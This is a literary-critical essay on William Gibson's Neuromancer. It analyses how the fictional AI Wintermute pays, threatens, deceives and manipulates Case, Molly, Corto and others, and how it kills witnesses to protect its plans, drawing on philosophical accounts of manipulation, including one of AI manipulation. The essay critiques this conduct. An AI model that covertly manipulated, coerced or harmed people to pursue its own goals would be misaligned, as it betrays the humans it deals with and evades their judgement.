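Manipulation usually leaves the victim making the decision. A litigant who fools a judge with forged letters manipulates him, but the judge still gives the verdict, for reasons that seem good to him. If the litigant instead has the judge replaced with his own man, he doesn't need to fool anyone. Wintermute's treatment of Corto seems closer to the second case. Corto was catatonic and deciding very little, so Wintermute had hardly any choice to steer and instead made someone who would choose what it wanted.

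Shmoop's *Neuromancer Theme of Manipulation* defines manipulation in the novel as an outside person or force changing someone against her will. This fits Corto awkwardly, since it is hard to say what he willed in Toulon. A broader definition, bypassing someone's reasoning, fits him better, but it also covers much milder cases, such as asking a grieving relative for a loan, and misses how Armitage's case differs from them. The relative may later realise what happened and demand his money back, while Armitage has no earlier self to return to except Corto, whose return destroys him.

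However, Wintermute did not replace Corto completely. Case reflects in chapter 16 that it had "convinced Corto that Armitage was the real thing", which suggests that some of Corto remained to be deceived. Wintermute also had to keep managing Armitage through Girling, which would hardly have been necessary if it had simply built a man who wanted what it wanted. It probably replaced most of Corto's personality and manipulated what was left. At the very end it apparently used plain deception again. Corto believed he was escaping from Siberia, and if Case is right about the voices on the radio, Wintermute was supplying sounds to match that belief.

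Wang argues more broadly that if Wintermute could turn Corto into a puppet, it is easy to imagine it commanding other people with just the right words. Case has a similar fear in chapter 10, when he wonders how subtle manipulation could be. But Corto is weak evidence for Wang's claim. He was already shattered and in an institution, and building the team that began with him took a very long time. Even then, the Armitage persona lasted only until the job became stressful. Wintermute has to pay, threaten and persuade Case and Molly, who still have minds of their own.

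### Whether it did Corto any good

Shmoop asks whether, given Corto's condition, the manipulation could be a moral act. A case can be made that it could. Everyone else, including his commanders, the politicians and a string of criminal employers, had used him and moved on. The experiment in Toulon helped no other patient, but after Wintermute reached Corto he could walk, talk, travel and run a complicated operation. Doctors also treat patients who are too ill to consent, and nobody thinks worse of a surgeon's work because he was paid for it. Some years of activity might seem better than the rest of his life in that ward, if that was the alternative.

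Armitage, rather than Corto, lived those years, and he spent his free time staring at a wall. Corto's illness seems to have continued underneath, since he came back with the same guilt and rage and promptly killed the pilot. The comparison with a paid surgeon also fails on an important point. A surgeon can earn his fee and also want the patient to get well, but Wintermute needed Corto not to recover, because a recovered Corto would remember the betrayal and might refuse to take orders from Girling's face. Wintermute restored his abilities but kept him from using them for himself, so he benefited only in a narrow sense.

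His death supports this judgement. *Something Bigger* says that Wintermute launches him into space once he has served his purpose, but omits how dangerous he had become. He had wrecked one computer, nearly wiped the one Case was using, and wanted to take everyone to Finland in the middle of the break-in. Wintermute had reason to stop him, but it is much less clear that it had to kill him. Corto was already leaving in a lifeboat, and with the hatch closed he would presumably have drifted away from the yacht alive. He would also have been a witness eager to testify against Wintermute, and the Turing Police were looking for him.

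Gibson doesn't say whether Wintermute considered this. But the AI had known for days that Armitage would fall apart, and the only preparation it mentions is that it will be counting on Case. The secret of the enzyme made Case desperate to reach the bridge, but Wintermute had given Armitage that secret and could give it to someone else.

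## How Wintermute moves the rest of the crew: payment, threat, hatred and killing

Wintermute cannot rebuild Case as it rebuilt Corto, because Case still has a working mind and dislikes being used. Case throws hot coffee at Armitage when they first meet, in a Chiba hotel in chapter 2. Armitage ducks and smiles, Molly tells Case to get his coffee, and soon Armitage is describing Case's life to him.

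### Case's cure and what came with it

Armitage says that "we" have a detailed model of Case, made by buying information on each of his aliases and running it through military software. According to the model, Case is suicidal, is trying to get someone on the street to kill him, and will succeed within a month. A medical projection also predicts that he will need a new pancreas within a year. The model is right that he is suicidal. In chapter 1 Case has already noticed that he no longer carries a weapon, that he makes the riskiest deals in the district, and that part of him is looking forward to the end.

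Armitage then offers to repair Case's nerves. Case says he doesn't believe it, then immediately asks for the terms. Armitage says, "Not very different than what you're used to." Case demands to hear them right away, but Gibson cuts to the clinic before anyone answers.

Wintermute pays for Case's cure by giving the clinic the surgical program that makes it possible. Molly says the program will put the surgeons three years ahead of their competitors. In chapter 3 she tells Case that they could have hired twenty world-class hackers for the program's market price, and that he was good, "but not that good". She can't explain why he was chosen. One plausible reason is that a successful hacker could turn the job down or walk away, whereas Case had spent all his money looking for a cure and nobody else could offer him one. Wintermute may also have chosen him for his wish to die, which it uses at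 the end.

Without asking Case's permission, the surgeons also gave him a new pancreas and put plugs in his liver, so that amphetamine and cocaine no longer affect him. He finds out in a bar when Molly tells him that he could eat a dozen of his pills without feeling anything. In chapter 3 Armitage says that the new organ has freed him from a dangerous dependency. Case replies that he was enjoying it. "Good, because you have a new one," Armitage says, and tells him about the fifteen toxin sacs bonded to the walls of his arteries. Each contains the fungal poison his former employers used on him. If Case finishes the job in time, Armitage can inject an enzyme that loosens the sacs without opening them, and a change of blood will then clear them out.

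The pancreas is less effective than Armitage thinks. In chapter 10 Case finds a stimulant that gets past it, and the after-effects leave him shaking at dinner that evening. He takes more the same night and is still weak when the Turing Police arrest him.

Case cannot check whether the sacs exist, but he doesn't have to be sure for the threat to work. Suppose he thinks there is only a one in five chance that they are real. If he leaves and they are real, he loses the matrix again, after a year of crying for it in his sleep. If he stays and they are not, he has wasted a few weeks on work he likes best. A threat like this works whenever the expected loss from disobeying is greater than the burden of obeying. That burden is small for Case, as Molly points out when she tells him he doesn't care that much anyway, because she saw him stroking his new computer.

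Case also has reason to think the sacs are fairly likely to be real. He knows that the poison exists, and the clinic replaced his blood, his spinal fluid and an organ while he was unconscious. No scan would show the sacs, so he can only find out for certain when they open, which would be too late. Armitage uses this uncertainty in chapter 7, when he tells Case that the sacs are starting to show wear, "but you don't know how much". Without a definite date to plan around, Case has a reason to hurry every day.

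Wintermute coerces Case as well as persuading him, though readers who mainly remember their long conversations might miss this. It often tells him the truth, but it does so after using the sacs to make sure he will lose what he most values if he refuses.

### Molly's pride and Riviera's show

Wintermute has no such hold on Molly. When Case asks her in chapter 3 what Armitage is using to control her, she says "Professional pride, baby, that's all." She later calls herself an easy make, because people who are good at something are what they do, and just as Case has to hack, she has to fight. She is also doing it for the money. At this stage she is close to an ordinary employee, except that she doesn't know who employs her and pays the Panther Moderns to find out. Once she has Wintermute's name, she becomes more curious and presses Case to talk to it because she wants to know why it is doing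 all this.

Wintermute apparently wanted more from Molly than competence in the break-in. In chapter 11, the evening before it, Armitage takes her and Case to a restaurant on Freeside where Riviera is performing. Riviera dedicates his piece, "The Doll", to 3Jane and "to another lady". He tells the audience about a man alone in a room who tries to imagine a woman one part at a time. As he speaks, the parts appear on a bed, starting with a hand that has burgundy nails like Molly's. The finished figure has her face. Riviera has sex with it on stage, and it extends its blades and cuts his back open. Case goes outside to be sick, and when he returns, Molly has left.

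Case finds Molly in a rented room in a brothel, where she explains why Riviera's show affected her so much. She paid for her blades and reflexes by working in a place like it, where a chip switched off her consciousness and the brothel's software ran her body. Her new implants interfered with the chip, and she began to remember the work as bad dreams. The owner learned what she was doing with her money and started renting her to customers with violent tastes. One night she regained consciousness with a senator beside her and a dead woman in the room. She apparently killed him and had to go into hiding.

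Molly thinks Wintermute arranged Riviera's show to make her keen to go into the villa after him. "I guess it wants me to hate him real bad," she says. The circumstances support her guess. Armitage tells Case that she has gone to prepare herself and that Case won't see her before the break-in, so her leaving seems to have been part of the plan. When Case finds her, Wintermute is already briefing her on the villa through a monitor on the wall. It is unclear whether Riviera knew about Molly's past or only happened on something close to it.

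Riviera needs little encouragement to be cruel. According to the file Molly has read, he can enjoy sex only if he knows he is betraying the person he desires, who must first love him. In three years in Istanbul he handed eighteen women over to the secret police. He is addicted to a mixture of cocaine and meperidine, a synthetic opioid. A policeman hired by Armitage helps abduct him, and Armitage pressures him into joining. Molly has to buy his drugs, and Armitage won't let her withhold them. The job also offers Riviera a chance to seduce and then betray a rich, lonely woman.

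Riviera's need to betray those who love him gets him into the villa, but it also suggests that he won't be loyal to people who merely employ him, and once inside he sides with 3Jane against the team. It is hard to tell whether Wintermute foresaw this and accepted the risk or thought the drugs would keep him obedient. Molly had foreseen something like it, since in chapter 7 she talks of buying "special insurance" on him, and towards the end she reveals that she has poisoned his drug supply.

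### 3Jane, the Zion elders and the Flatline

Wintermute's influence on 3Jane is harder to trace, because the story follows Case and he never sees her talk with Wintermute. In chapter 12, a tourist who knows her tells him that she gets very bored in the villa and that her father lets her out only occasionally, with a bodyguard. So she badly wants entertainment when Riviera performs. Case sees her leaning over the balcony with her eyes fixed on the stage, and by that night she has invited Riviera home.

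Wintermute had been influencing 3Jane before this. In chapter 17 it tells Case that she found a way to tamper with the program controlling her father's frozen sleep, and admits that it gave her "the odd hint". It doesn't say when this began or whether she knew where the hints came from. Neuromancer also used to speak to her, so she was presumably accustomed to hearing from the family's AIs. She understands that one of them is manipulating Molly, but it is less clear whether she thinks it is manipulating her too.

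In Zion, Wintermute presents itself as something close to a prophet. Thirty hours before the crew arrives, the colony's two surviving founders hear a voice over the radio. It plays them "a mighty dub", the bass-heavy music the colony treats as worship, and tells them to help Molly and Case, who may serve as a tool of the Final Days. It also tells them to send Maelcum and his tug to Freeside. Case tells the founders the voice is an AI that probably searched their recordings and put together music it thought they would like.

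The founders already have doubts. The one who came from Los Angeles says that if these are the Final Days they must expect false prophets, and later that they may have been mistaken. The other answers, "Measure twice, cut once." They still send Maelcum with the tug Wintermute wants, but they also send Aerol in a second ship to watch over him, as some protection for the colony in case the voice was lying. Maelcum later does more than anyone asked. Before he enters the villa with Case, he says that this is not Zion's fight, but that God wants him to bring Molly out. By then he is acting from loyalty and faith, which Wintermute did little to create.

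The Flatline has the least choice of anyone. When Case proposes their first job together, the construct asks whether he is going to tell it that it has a choice. Nobody needs to threaten or pay it, because Case can connect and disconnect it as he likes. It asks only to be erased, and it asks Case rather than Wintermute. The Turing agents would have granted this wish, since they planned to wipe the construct with a pulse weapon. Case may have failed to erase it, because on the novel's last page he hears close by "the laugh that wasn't laughter", which has been the Flatline's throughout the book.

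The construct is also useful in a way that Wintermute may not have planned. In chapter 14, after the agents' deaths, Case suggests giving up and offers to take the Flatline with him. The Flatline asks if he wants to see what the Chinese program can do. Case hesitates, looks at the ice, and agrees to go on. Armitage had needed poison to keep him on the job. Here curiosity about the work persuades him in a few seconds, although the poison is still in him when he decides.

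### Case's rage

Wintermute also wants Case to hate someone. Case's anger begins in chapter 9 with what Wintermute calls a slip. Wintermute has put him in a simulation made from his memories, where Linda Lee gives him a cigarette, offers him a place to sleep and then vanishes. Wintermute apologises and says that it had hoped to speak through her, but that her emotional charge made this tricky. Case does not notice his anger until chapter 11, and in chapter 12 he traces it back to this moment. He values the anger because it is the first thing he has felt in years.

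Wintermute also makes Case angrier about Linda's murder. On the night of Riviera's show, it appears on the screen in Case's hotel room and says he must suspect it of ordering her death. It denies having done so, then tells him that she stole from him out of love, so that he would care, and that he couldn't handle it. Case punches the glass. When he repeats the conversation to Molly, she says Wintermute may want him to hate something too. He says maybe he hates Wintermute, and she answers that maybe he hates himself.

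Wintermute seems to have expected Case's anger to turn on it, and had already started preparing another target. In chapter 10 Case dreams about the summer when he was fifteen and burned a wasps' nest with a flamethrower. The nest broke open, exposing rows of hatching cells full of blind, moving larvae, which horrified him. The dream follows his memory closely, except that the nest has the Tessier-Ashpool logo pressed into its side. In chapter 14 Wintermute holds up the burnt nest and says that it planted the dream using the hologram equipment in the hotel window. It tells Case that the nest is the closest thing in his memory to what the family wanted to become, and that he should hate them rather than Wintermute, though it calls this the "same difference."

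Case objects that the Tessier-Ashpools never did anything to him, and finds that he can't feel angry. His anger had also left him during his arrest earlier that day, when he was ready to give in. Wintermute can provoke Case, but it can't keep him angry or choose whom he is angry with.

In chapter 23, Wintermute tries again as Case steers the icebreaker towards the lock on the hardwiring and the programs guarding the cores are about to attack. "Hate'll get you through," it tells him, adding that the brain has many little triggers. When Case asks whom he should hate, Wintermute answers, "Who do you love?"

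Case dives at the defences, driven by self-loathing, and for a moment he flies better than he ever has. Gibson attributes this to "the clarity and singleness of his wish to die". Molly's guess was right, and so was the profile Armitage described in chapter 2. Any competent hacker might have run the icebreaker most of the way, but the last stretch required someone who did not care whether he came back. This may answer Molly's question about why Wintermute spent so much on Case, although Wintermute never says so.

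### The killings

Wintermute also kills to protect its plans. In chapter 15, Molly finds the key to the room that holds the talking head. Through the link that lets Case share her senses, she tells him what Wintermute has told her about the key. Twenty years earlier, when Wintermute had little power, it was using the villa's security and cleaning systems to keep track of where things were. It saw somebody lose the key and got an eight-year-old boy to leave it in a drawer. Then it killed the boy so that nobody would find the key. Molly doesn't say how Wintermute persuaded him or how he died.

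This is the earliest killing that Wintermute admits to, and the hardest to excuse. The boy was not threatening anyone, but he knew where a key was and might have mentioned it. Wintermute killed him to remove this small risk to its plan, even though it had no crew yet and no prospect of using the key for years.

The three Turing agents were a more serious threat. In chapter 13 they take Case across a bridge on Freeside at gunpoint. A pilotless aircraft dives at them. Its propeller kills one agent, then it hits the railing and carries a second over the edge. A gardening robot drops out of a tree onto the third as he chases Case. Wintermute later says that it had to do it, and that they would have killed Case without thinking twice. This is partly true, since one agent had told Case to come with them or die on the spot. But the agents wanted him alive as a witness, and Wintermute had most to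 fear from the trial at which he would have testified.

The agents also tell Case that fourteen innocent people died in the theft at Sense/Net. Wintermute's money paid for that operation, but the Panther Moderns designed the panic, and Armitage complained afterwards that they had let it get out of control. Nothing suggests that Wintermute wanted those deaths, but it is responsible for them in the way that anyone who hires reckless people for a dangerous job is responsible for what they do.

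Ashpool's death has too many causes to assign to one person. Molly finds him killing himself in chapter 15 and shoots a poisoned dart into his eye. In chapter 17, Wintermute says that he had been ready to die for a long time, that 3Jane finally drove him to it by tampering with his frozen sleep, and that she therefore basically killed him. It mentions last that it gave 3Jane hints. Wintermute had a possible motive. Ashpool told Molly that the corporation's computers had woken him to report that the AIs were mad, and that he had promised to deal with the problem. But Wintermute doesn't claim to have wanted him dead, and it is unclear how much its hints contributed.

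Wintermute probably did not kill Linda Lee. In chapter 2, one of the killers tells Molly that they noticed Linda when she tried to sell Case's stolen memory and decided it was cheaper to kill her than to pay her. The bag of ginger that Molly brings back points to Deane, the smuggler. In chapter 10, Case wonders whether Deane was following Wintermute's orders, but admits he has no reason to think so. Wintermute denies killing her, but the denial by itself is weak evidence because Wintermute needed Case's help.

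Neuromancer's account is better evidence of whether Wintermute murdered Linda. In chapter 21 Neuromancer tells Case that it saw her death coming in her need for him, in the code of his door lock and in Deane's account with a shirtmaker. It says that it stepped in, meaning that it took a copy of her into itself. It has been trying to stop Case from helping Wintermute, and nothing would have served it better than to tell him that Wintermute had murdered her, but it doesn't accuse Wintermute of this.

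### Trade, coercion and manipulation

| Person | Lever | What the person knew | What Wintermute gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | A cure, followed by the threat of the toxin sacs | He learned about the sacs only after the surgery and could not check them | A hacker who could not afford to leave |
| Case | A planted dream and provocation about Linda | He did not know that the dream was planted until Wintermute told him | The hatred that carried him through the last defences |
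| Molly | Pay, professional pride and Riviera's show | She knew who her employer was and guessed what the show was for | A fighter with a personal reason to enter the villa |
| Riviera | Abduction, drugs and the chance to betray 3Jane | He knew that his task was to get himself invited and let Molly in | An invitation to the villa |
| 3Jane | Hints about her father's frozen sleep, and Riviera | She knew that Wintermute was manipulating Molly, but perhaps not that it had influenced her | A way to reach the only person who had the word |
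| The Zion founders | A voice that spoke of the Final Days | They suspected a false prophet, and Case told them it was an AI | A tug and two pilots |
| The Flatline | None needed, since others switch it on and off | It knew that it was a recording and had no choice | A skilled and predictable hacker |
| The boy with the key | Unknown | Probably nothing about the plan | A hidden key |

Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, treats manipulation as one way of influencing people, distinct from coercion and rational persuasion. Much of what Wintermute does is not manipulation in this sense. Molly's wages and the crew's rent in Zion are trades. The toxin sacs are coercion. Giving Case a new pancreas while he was unconscious and knocking Riviera out with a drugged dart are force, because neither man had a decision to make.

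The cure is harder to classify. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes manipulation as a means of getting a person to do something he was not initially inclined to do. Case already wanted his nerves repaired, so the offer resembled a fair trade. But when he asked for the terms, Armitage said they were much like his usual ones, which was false because this job also put poison in his arteries. Wintermute therefore got his agreement partly by deception and relied on coercion after the surgery.

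Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. The thesis *Manipulation and Influence* discusses three kinds of account, which explain manipulation as bypassing or subverting someone's reason, as pressure, or as trickery. Noggle, who proposed the trickery account, gives an example in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). A man called Irving has failed to give a woman called Tonya good reasons to do what he wants, and he doesn't want to use force. He might instead charm her, exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, or put her in an emotional state that makes his plan seem more appropriate than it is.

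*Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) discusses Noggle's view that the influencer's own standard settles which emotions are appropriate. A dealer who gets a customer excited about a painting manipulates her if he thinks it is rubbish, but not if he sincerely thinks it is a masterpiece, even if he is mistaken.

By this test the wasp dream is manipulation, and Wintermute all but admits it. It tells Case to hate the Tessier-Ashpools instead of itself and says it makes no difference which he hates, so it isn't trying to give him an accurate view of who has wronged him. The voice in Zion is probably manipulation too, unless Wintermute really believes that it is bringing about the Final Days. Molly's hatred of Riviera, by contrast, was reasonable, because he humiliated her in public and would gladly have done worse. If Wintermute arranged the insult, it wronged her, but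 it did not need to give her a mistaken feeling.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines an AI system as manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person, and does so intentionally and covertly. This excludes the sacs, since a threat works only if the victim knows about it, but includes the dream, which Wintermute planted while Case slept and kept secret for as long as it needed to.

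The two tests give different answers for the last stage of Case's rage. By chapter 23 nothing is hidden. Wintermute tells Case that he has to hate, and Case asks it whom, like a boxer asking his trainer to make him angry before a fight. This isn't manipulation if manipulation has to be covert, but it probably is if inducing a feeling without caring whether it fits is enough, because Wintermute wants Case to hate and shows no interest in whether the hatred is deserved.

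It seems more accurate to judge the process as a whole. Case does agree to the last push, but Wintermute has spent days working to make him angry, at first without telling him, and the poison is still in his arteries. Unlike the boxer, who chose his trainer and can stop the fight, Case can stop only by losing access to the matrix for good.

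## Borrowed faces: how Wintermute speaks to people

After its first attempt to talk to Case, Wintermute always appears to him in the likeness of someone he knows. It rarely pretends to be that person. In nearly all of these conversations Case knows he is talking to an AI, and he often says so before Wintermute does. The likenesses still affect him, so they must do more than disguise the speaker.

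### The pay phones

Wintermute first contacts Case in chapter 7, without a face. Case is looking for cigarettes in the lobby of the Istanbul Hilton when the nearest pay phone in a row rings. He picks it up automatically. A synthetic voice greets him by name, gives its own name and says it is time they talked. He hangs up. He walks back along the row, and each phone rings once as he passes.

Wintermute tells Case only its name, but by ringing the phones in turn it also shows that it knows exactly where he is. It wants a conversation, and later tells him it was ready for one that day. Molly had recently urged Case to talk to it. When she asks why he hung up, he says it could have been anybody, which Gibson calls a lie. She suggests he was scared, and he shrugs.

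The phone call is Wintermute's most candid approach to Case, since it uses a machine's voice and its own name, but it fails. The lack of a face may not be the only reason, because a row of phones ringing one after another would frighten most people, whoever was calling.

### Deane's office

In chapter 9, Case goes looking for Wintermute in the matrix because Molly insists. As he nears the white cube, a dark sphere comes out of it and catches him. Maelcum sees Case's brain activity go flat for forty seconds. During that time, Case wakes up in a simulation of Chiba with no memory of the job and finds Linda Lee in an arcade. The simulation deceives him completely for a short time.

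Then Linda vanishes and Case's memory returns. He finds a matchbook with the name of Julius Deane, the smuggler, printed on it and takes it as an invitation. In Deane's empty office he picks up a revolver and shoots a hole in the desk. Deane steps out of the shadows and admits that Case is right about what the place is and what Deane himself is.

Deane suits what follows, which is mostly a briefing, because Case went to him for information in Chiba. Wintermute keeps Deane's sweets, fussy manners and habit of calling people "old son". It confirms that it arranges things for Armitage, that there is another AI in Rio and that Corto's story is true. It wants Case to carry on when Armitage breaks down. Case listens with the gun on his thigh, and when Wintermute says it will be counting on him, he shoots Deane in the mouth.

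Case knows he hasn't killed anyone, but in chapter 10 he lies awake seeing Deane's shattered head, no matter how often he tells himself that it wasn't Deane and never happened. He also starts to wonder whether the real Deane had Linda murdered on Wintermute's orders. The likeness hadn't fooled Case, but it still changed what he felt and suspected, this time to Wintermute's disadvantage.

### The pimp and the Finn

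Wintermute next appears in chapter 11 as Lonny Zone, a pimp from Chiba. Molly has disappeared after Riviera's show, and Case has set the Flatline to break into Freeside's computers and find her. Wintermute wants him to stop because the search is attracting attention. It admits that Case's behaviour is "outside the profile" and refuses to say where Molly is. It then brings up Linda, telling him that women like her are "a generic product in my line of work".

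Only a pimp could plausibly say this. It would have made little sense in the voice from the pay phone. From Zone, who sold women like Linda, it is an insult, and Case tries to punch him through the glass. But the insult doesn't achieve what Wintermute wanted, because the Flatline has already found an address and Case goes there.

From chapter 14 onwards, Wintermute usually appears as the Finn, who had helped Case and Molly trace their employer and had travelled with them to Istanbul. Case lands in a copy of the Finn's shop and says "Wintermute", and a voice behind him agrees. Wintermute explains that a word must be spoken to a terminal and shows him the room where the terminal is. It wants him to hate the Tessier-Ashpools and to understand what Molly has to do. Case complains that Wintermute gets on his nerves by appearing as people he knows. When he hears that Wintermute will cease to exist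 after the break-in, he says that's fine with him.

In chapter 17 Wintermute appears in the matrix as the Finn, strolling across the bridge that the icebreaker has built there. Wintermute says it has never tried this before. After it talks about compulsion and promises payment, Case has to fight an urge to strangle the figure, even though it has no throat.

Wintermute makes its largest request in chapter 18, when it appears as the Finn on a monitor aboard Maelcum's tug. Molly is a prisoner, and Wintermute wants Case and Maelcum to enter the villa, get the word from 3Jane and kill Riviera. Case tells Maelcum that the face is only a picture of someone Case knows, meant to make them feel at home. He then points out, with some pleasure, that Wintermute has stranded them by wrecking the yacht's controls. Maelcum reminds him that their own ship is a tug, and the Finn smiles.

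By chapter 19, Case can choose the face Wintermute uses. Inside the villa, he asks whether it has to look like that. Wintermute turns into Zone and offers him anything he wants. "No," Case says, "use the Finn."

### Where the faces come from

Wintermute builds its simulations from the listener's memory. It reaches Case through the unit in his deck that lets him share Molly's senses, and says that it taps his memories, sorts them and feeds them back. Case objects that his memory isn't good enough to produce a whole shop. Wintermute answers that everybody's memory is good enough, although few people can get at it. It says that if Case could lay the copy over the real shop, he would notice some differences, but perhaps fewer than he'd expect. He could also walk outside, through the parts of the city he has seen.

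When Wintermute shows Case the Villa Straylight, it apologises for the lack of detail, because Case has never been there and knows only what he has picked up through Molly. It also denies that it can read his mind, telling him, "I can access your memory, but that's not the same as your mind." It can find out how the Finn sounds to Case, but it doesn't know how Case will respond to him, which may be why Case keeps surprising it.

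Case's memory can't directly explain every appearance, though. Wintermute also briefs Molly as the Finn on an ordinary monitor, while she is not connected to the matrix. It may be using Case's memories of him, but Gibson doesn't say.

In chapter 17, Molly gives the fullest account of the faces. She says Wintermute told her that each one is a template, a model of a personality, and that it uses real people's profiles "as valves" to gear itself down enough to communicate. In chapter 18, Wintermute tells Case that the faces aren't masks, and that it needs them to talk because it doesn't have much of a personality. This is a reasonable distinction, since Wintermute has no face of its own to hide.

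Wintermute probably overstates its need for a borrowed personality. It speaks without one on the pay phone, and it guides Molly through the villa with short messages in her field of vision, such as directions to the right drawer. But these are greetings and instructions, and whenever it explains itself to Case at length, it does so as somebody else. It may therefore need a borrowed personality for conversation, even if it doesn't need one to communicate.

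The templates also fit what Wintermute says about improvisation. In Deane's office it tells Case that it prefers "situations to plans" and has to deal with "givens". The people in Case's memory are givens too, and Wintermute switched to Deane when Linda proved too hard to control. Vanderbilt University's *Wintermute, Neuromancer and Manipulation* (2015), a class blog post, credits Wintermute with both strategic planning and careful improvisation. This seems fairer than Wintermute's own description, which understates how calculating it is, given that it hid a key and waited twenty years to use it.

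### Neuromancer's beach

Neuromancer has a face of its own, but it borrows the Finn's to catch Case. In chapter 20, Case and Maelcum reach the villa's library, where the Finn appears on a monitor and tells Case to connect his deck. The small drone that has been guiding them throws itself at Case's ankle and climbs his leg, but he knocks it away. The Finn says the drone has burned out and tells him to forget it, and Case connects.

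Case finds himself on a cold, empty beach and soon works out that the Finn on the monitor was Neuromancer, and that Wintermute had been using the drone to warn him. He is almost certainly right. Wintermute had told him in chapter 14 that its "other lobe" was on to them and that one burning bush looks much like another. Neuromancer exploited Case's habit of treating the Finn's face as a sign that Wintermute was speaking.

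On the beach, Case finds Linda in a concrete bunker and guesses at once that she is bait. He refuses her food and her bed, and tells her while she sleeps that she is dead and never meant anything to him. He had blamed Wintermute for showing him her face on a dead girl in Ashpool's room, but he now decides that Neuromancer did it, by altering what he saw through Molly's eyes.

Linda, however, doesn't behave like bait. She apologises for stealing from Case, cries when he is unkind and says she was doing fine by herself. She also remembers things he never knew. When she tried to open his stolen computer memory, she saw pictures of her childhood, including her father before he left and a painted wooden duck he had given her. Case says the memory held no pictures. According to Neuromancer, this was when it copied her.

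LitCharts' *Neuromancer / Rio Character Analysis* contrasts Wintermute's puppets with the people Neuromancer makes, who have thoughts and behave unpredictably. The contrast is sound, because Wintermute speaks through Deane and the Finn, while the Linda that Neuromancer makes speaks for herself and means what she says. But the guide goes too far in saying that Neuromancer creates life, since it copied a woman who was already alive.

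On the second night Case sleeps with Linda. Gibson stresses that Case still knows the beach is a coded model of a stranger's memory, but no longer cares. In the morning Linda tells him about a city along the shore that gets smaller as you walk towards it. Neuromancer, the boy who lives on the beach, calls it an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole. According to George Mason University's notes, an object there appears to freeze, and time would stop for anyone inside. This accurately describes what Neuromancer is offering Case when he tells him, "If your woman is a ghost, she doesn't know it. Neither will you."

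Case leaves all the same, after giving Linda his jacket in case she is really there and gets cold. Zion's music helps him decide. Wintermute had Maelcum put headphones on him, and Case has been hearing the beat since before dawn. The two doses of stimulant in his blood also help. Only about five minutes have passed in the library.

### Which twin manipulates more deeply

Neuromancer tells Case that its methods are "far more subtle" than Wintermute's, and the beach scene largely supports this. Wintermute works on Case's anger, which keeps fading, and his fear of the poison, while Neuromancer offers him Linda, whom he misses. Wintermute had also tried to use Linda, but it lost control of the scene within minutes. Neuromancer succeeds with her because it doesn't try to control what she says.

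Neuromancer also wants more from Case than Wintermute does. Wintermute needs him to do a job, after which he can live as he likes, while Neuromancer wants him to stay for good in a place where he will eventually be unable to tell that anything is wrong. If he had agreed, he could not have found out later what had happened to him and objected.

Neuromancer's defenders could point out that it tells Case where he is and lets him go, whereas Wintermute never gives him a free way out of the job. Neuromancer may also sincerely believe in the life it offers, which would count in its favour by Noggle's test. That sincerity may excuse the offer, but it doesn't excuse the trick with the monitor, in which Neuromancer posed as an ally to bring Case there. Neuromancer also uses Linda without telling her that she is dead or why Case has come.

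On balance, Neuromancer affects Case more deeply than Wintermute does, while Wintermute manipulates more people for longer and gets what it wants. Wintermute affects Corto even more deeply than Neuromancer affects Case on the beach, but Corto is in no condition to resist.

### When the listener knows

Wintermute sometimes uses faces to deceive. When Case and Maelcum enter the villa in chapter 19, it shows the man on duty a picture of 8Jean, a member of the family, waiting impatiently at a hatch. The man opens the door and finds two strangers with a shotgun. This is ordinary deception about identity, but Wintermute's use of General Girling's likeness with Armitage is less clear-cut.

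Wintermute speaks to Case and Molly in the likeness of particular people, and they know that it is not those people. This might be called disclosed impersonation. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to sell the family farm, and her brother, who wants the money, pleads with her in a perfect imitation of their dead father's voice. She knows it is her brother, and he has given her no new reason to sell, but saying no to him may now feel like saying no to her father.

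In the novel, Molly and Case similarly respond to the Finn as a man, even though they know he is a template. Molly says in chapter 15 that she "almost thought he was the Finn" if she wasn't careful, although she knew who was briefing her. When Case calls Wintermute "he" in the same chapter, the Flatline tells him to say "it", a correction the Flatline says it keeps making.

The Finn's way of talking also makes alarming things sound normal. When Case accuses Wintermute of killing the Turing agents, it shrugs and says "Hadda." The word sounds like a small-time New York crook's regret about a rough business. The same word in the flat voice from the pay phone might have reminded Case that he was working for a machine that had just killed three people.

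Case follows the practical directions Wintermute gives him as the Finn, which is how Neuromancer catches him, but a friend's face doesn't make him believe Wintermute's promises. In chapter 17 he tells the Flatline that he doesn't trust Wintermute to give him the cure for the toxin sacs, and the Flatline replies that Case may be getting smart.

If manipulation has to be covert, the borrowed faces don't qualify in most of these conversations, because Case knows who is speaking and has a good idea of why it looks like the Finn. If manipulation can also be open, a useful test is whether the listener would have reacted differently to the same words in the synthetic voice, and whether he would accept that difference if he thought about it.

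By this test the Finn in chapter 19 is harmless, because Case asked for him, much as a driver might choose an actor's voice for her car's directions. In chapter 11, though, Case didn't ask to hear about Linda from Zone, a pimp, and the choice of speaker made the words hurt more without making them any truer. Wintermute claims it needs a face to talk, but that doesn't excuse using Zone's, because it could have used another. Deane falls in between. His manner makes a strange briefing easier to follow, but it also makes the AI seem more like an old acquaintance.

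The coda gives another reason to doubt that Wintermute used faces only out of necessity. Taciuch argues that Wintermute has no self until it joins with Neuromancer. If so, the merged mind should have its own personality and no need for templates, but it still appears to Case as the Finn, on a hotel wall screen. Perhaps it is being considerate, since Case chose this face, though after it has gone he throws a steel star into the screen and says, "I don't need you."

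## How critics have read Wintermute: liberation, capital, demon and alien mind

Critics disagree about what kind of thing Wintermute is, and Case never decides either. They have read it as a rebel against human control, as a boss or a company asset, as a demon, and as a mind too strange for people to understand. Each reading has some basis in the text, and nothing Gibson has said about writing the novel suggests he had settled on one.

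### How Gibson wrote the book

Gibson had published only a few stories, each of which took him about three months, when Terry Carr asked him for a novel. He thought he was four or five years away from being ready, but said yes almost without thinking. In *An Interview with William Gibson*, the critic Larry McCaffery asked him what got the book going, and he answered, "Panic. Blind animal panic." He was so afraid of losing the reader's attention that he tried to put a hook on every page. He took Molly from one of his stories and the setting from another, and chose a traditional heist plot because he wanted a structure he knew would work. He rewrote the first two-thirds a dozen times, partly to hide "some of the shabbier coincidences". He never had a clear idea of the ending, except that the characters "had to score big".

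Gibson also knew very little about computers. He had never owned one and did not know that they had disc drives. He first heard of a "virus program" from a former Pentagon computer operator over drinks, and he didn't meet people who really understood the term until after the book came out. He told McCaffery that computers in his books are "simply a metaphor for human memory". He was interested in how memory makes people who they are and how easily it can change.

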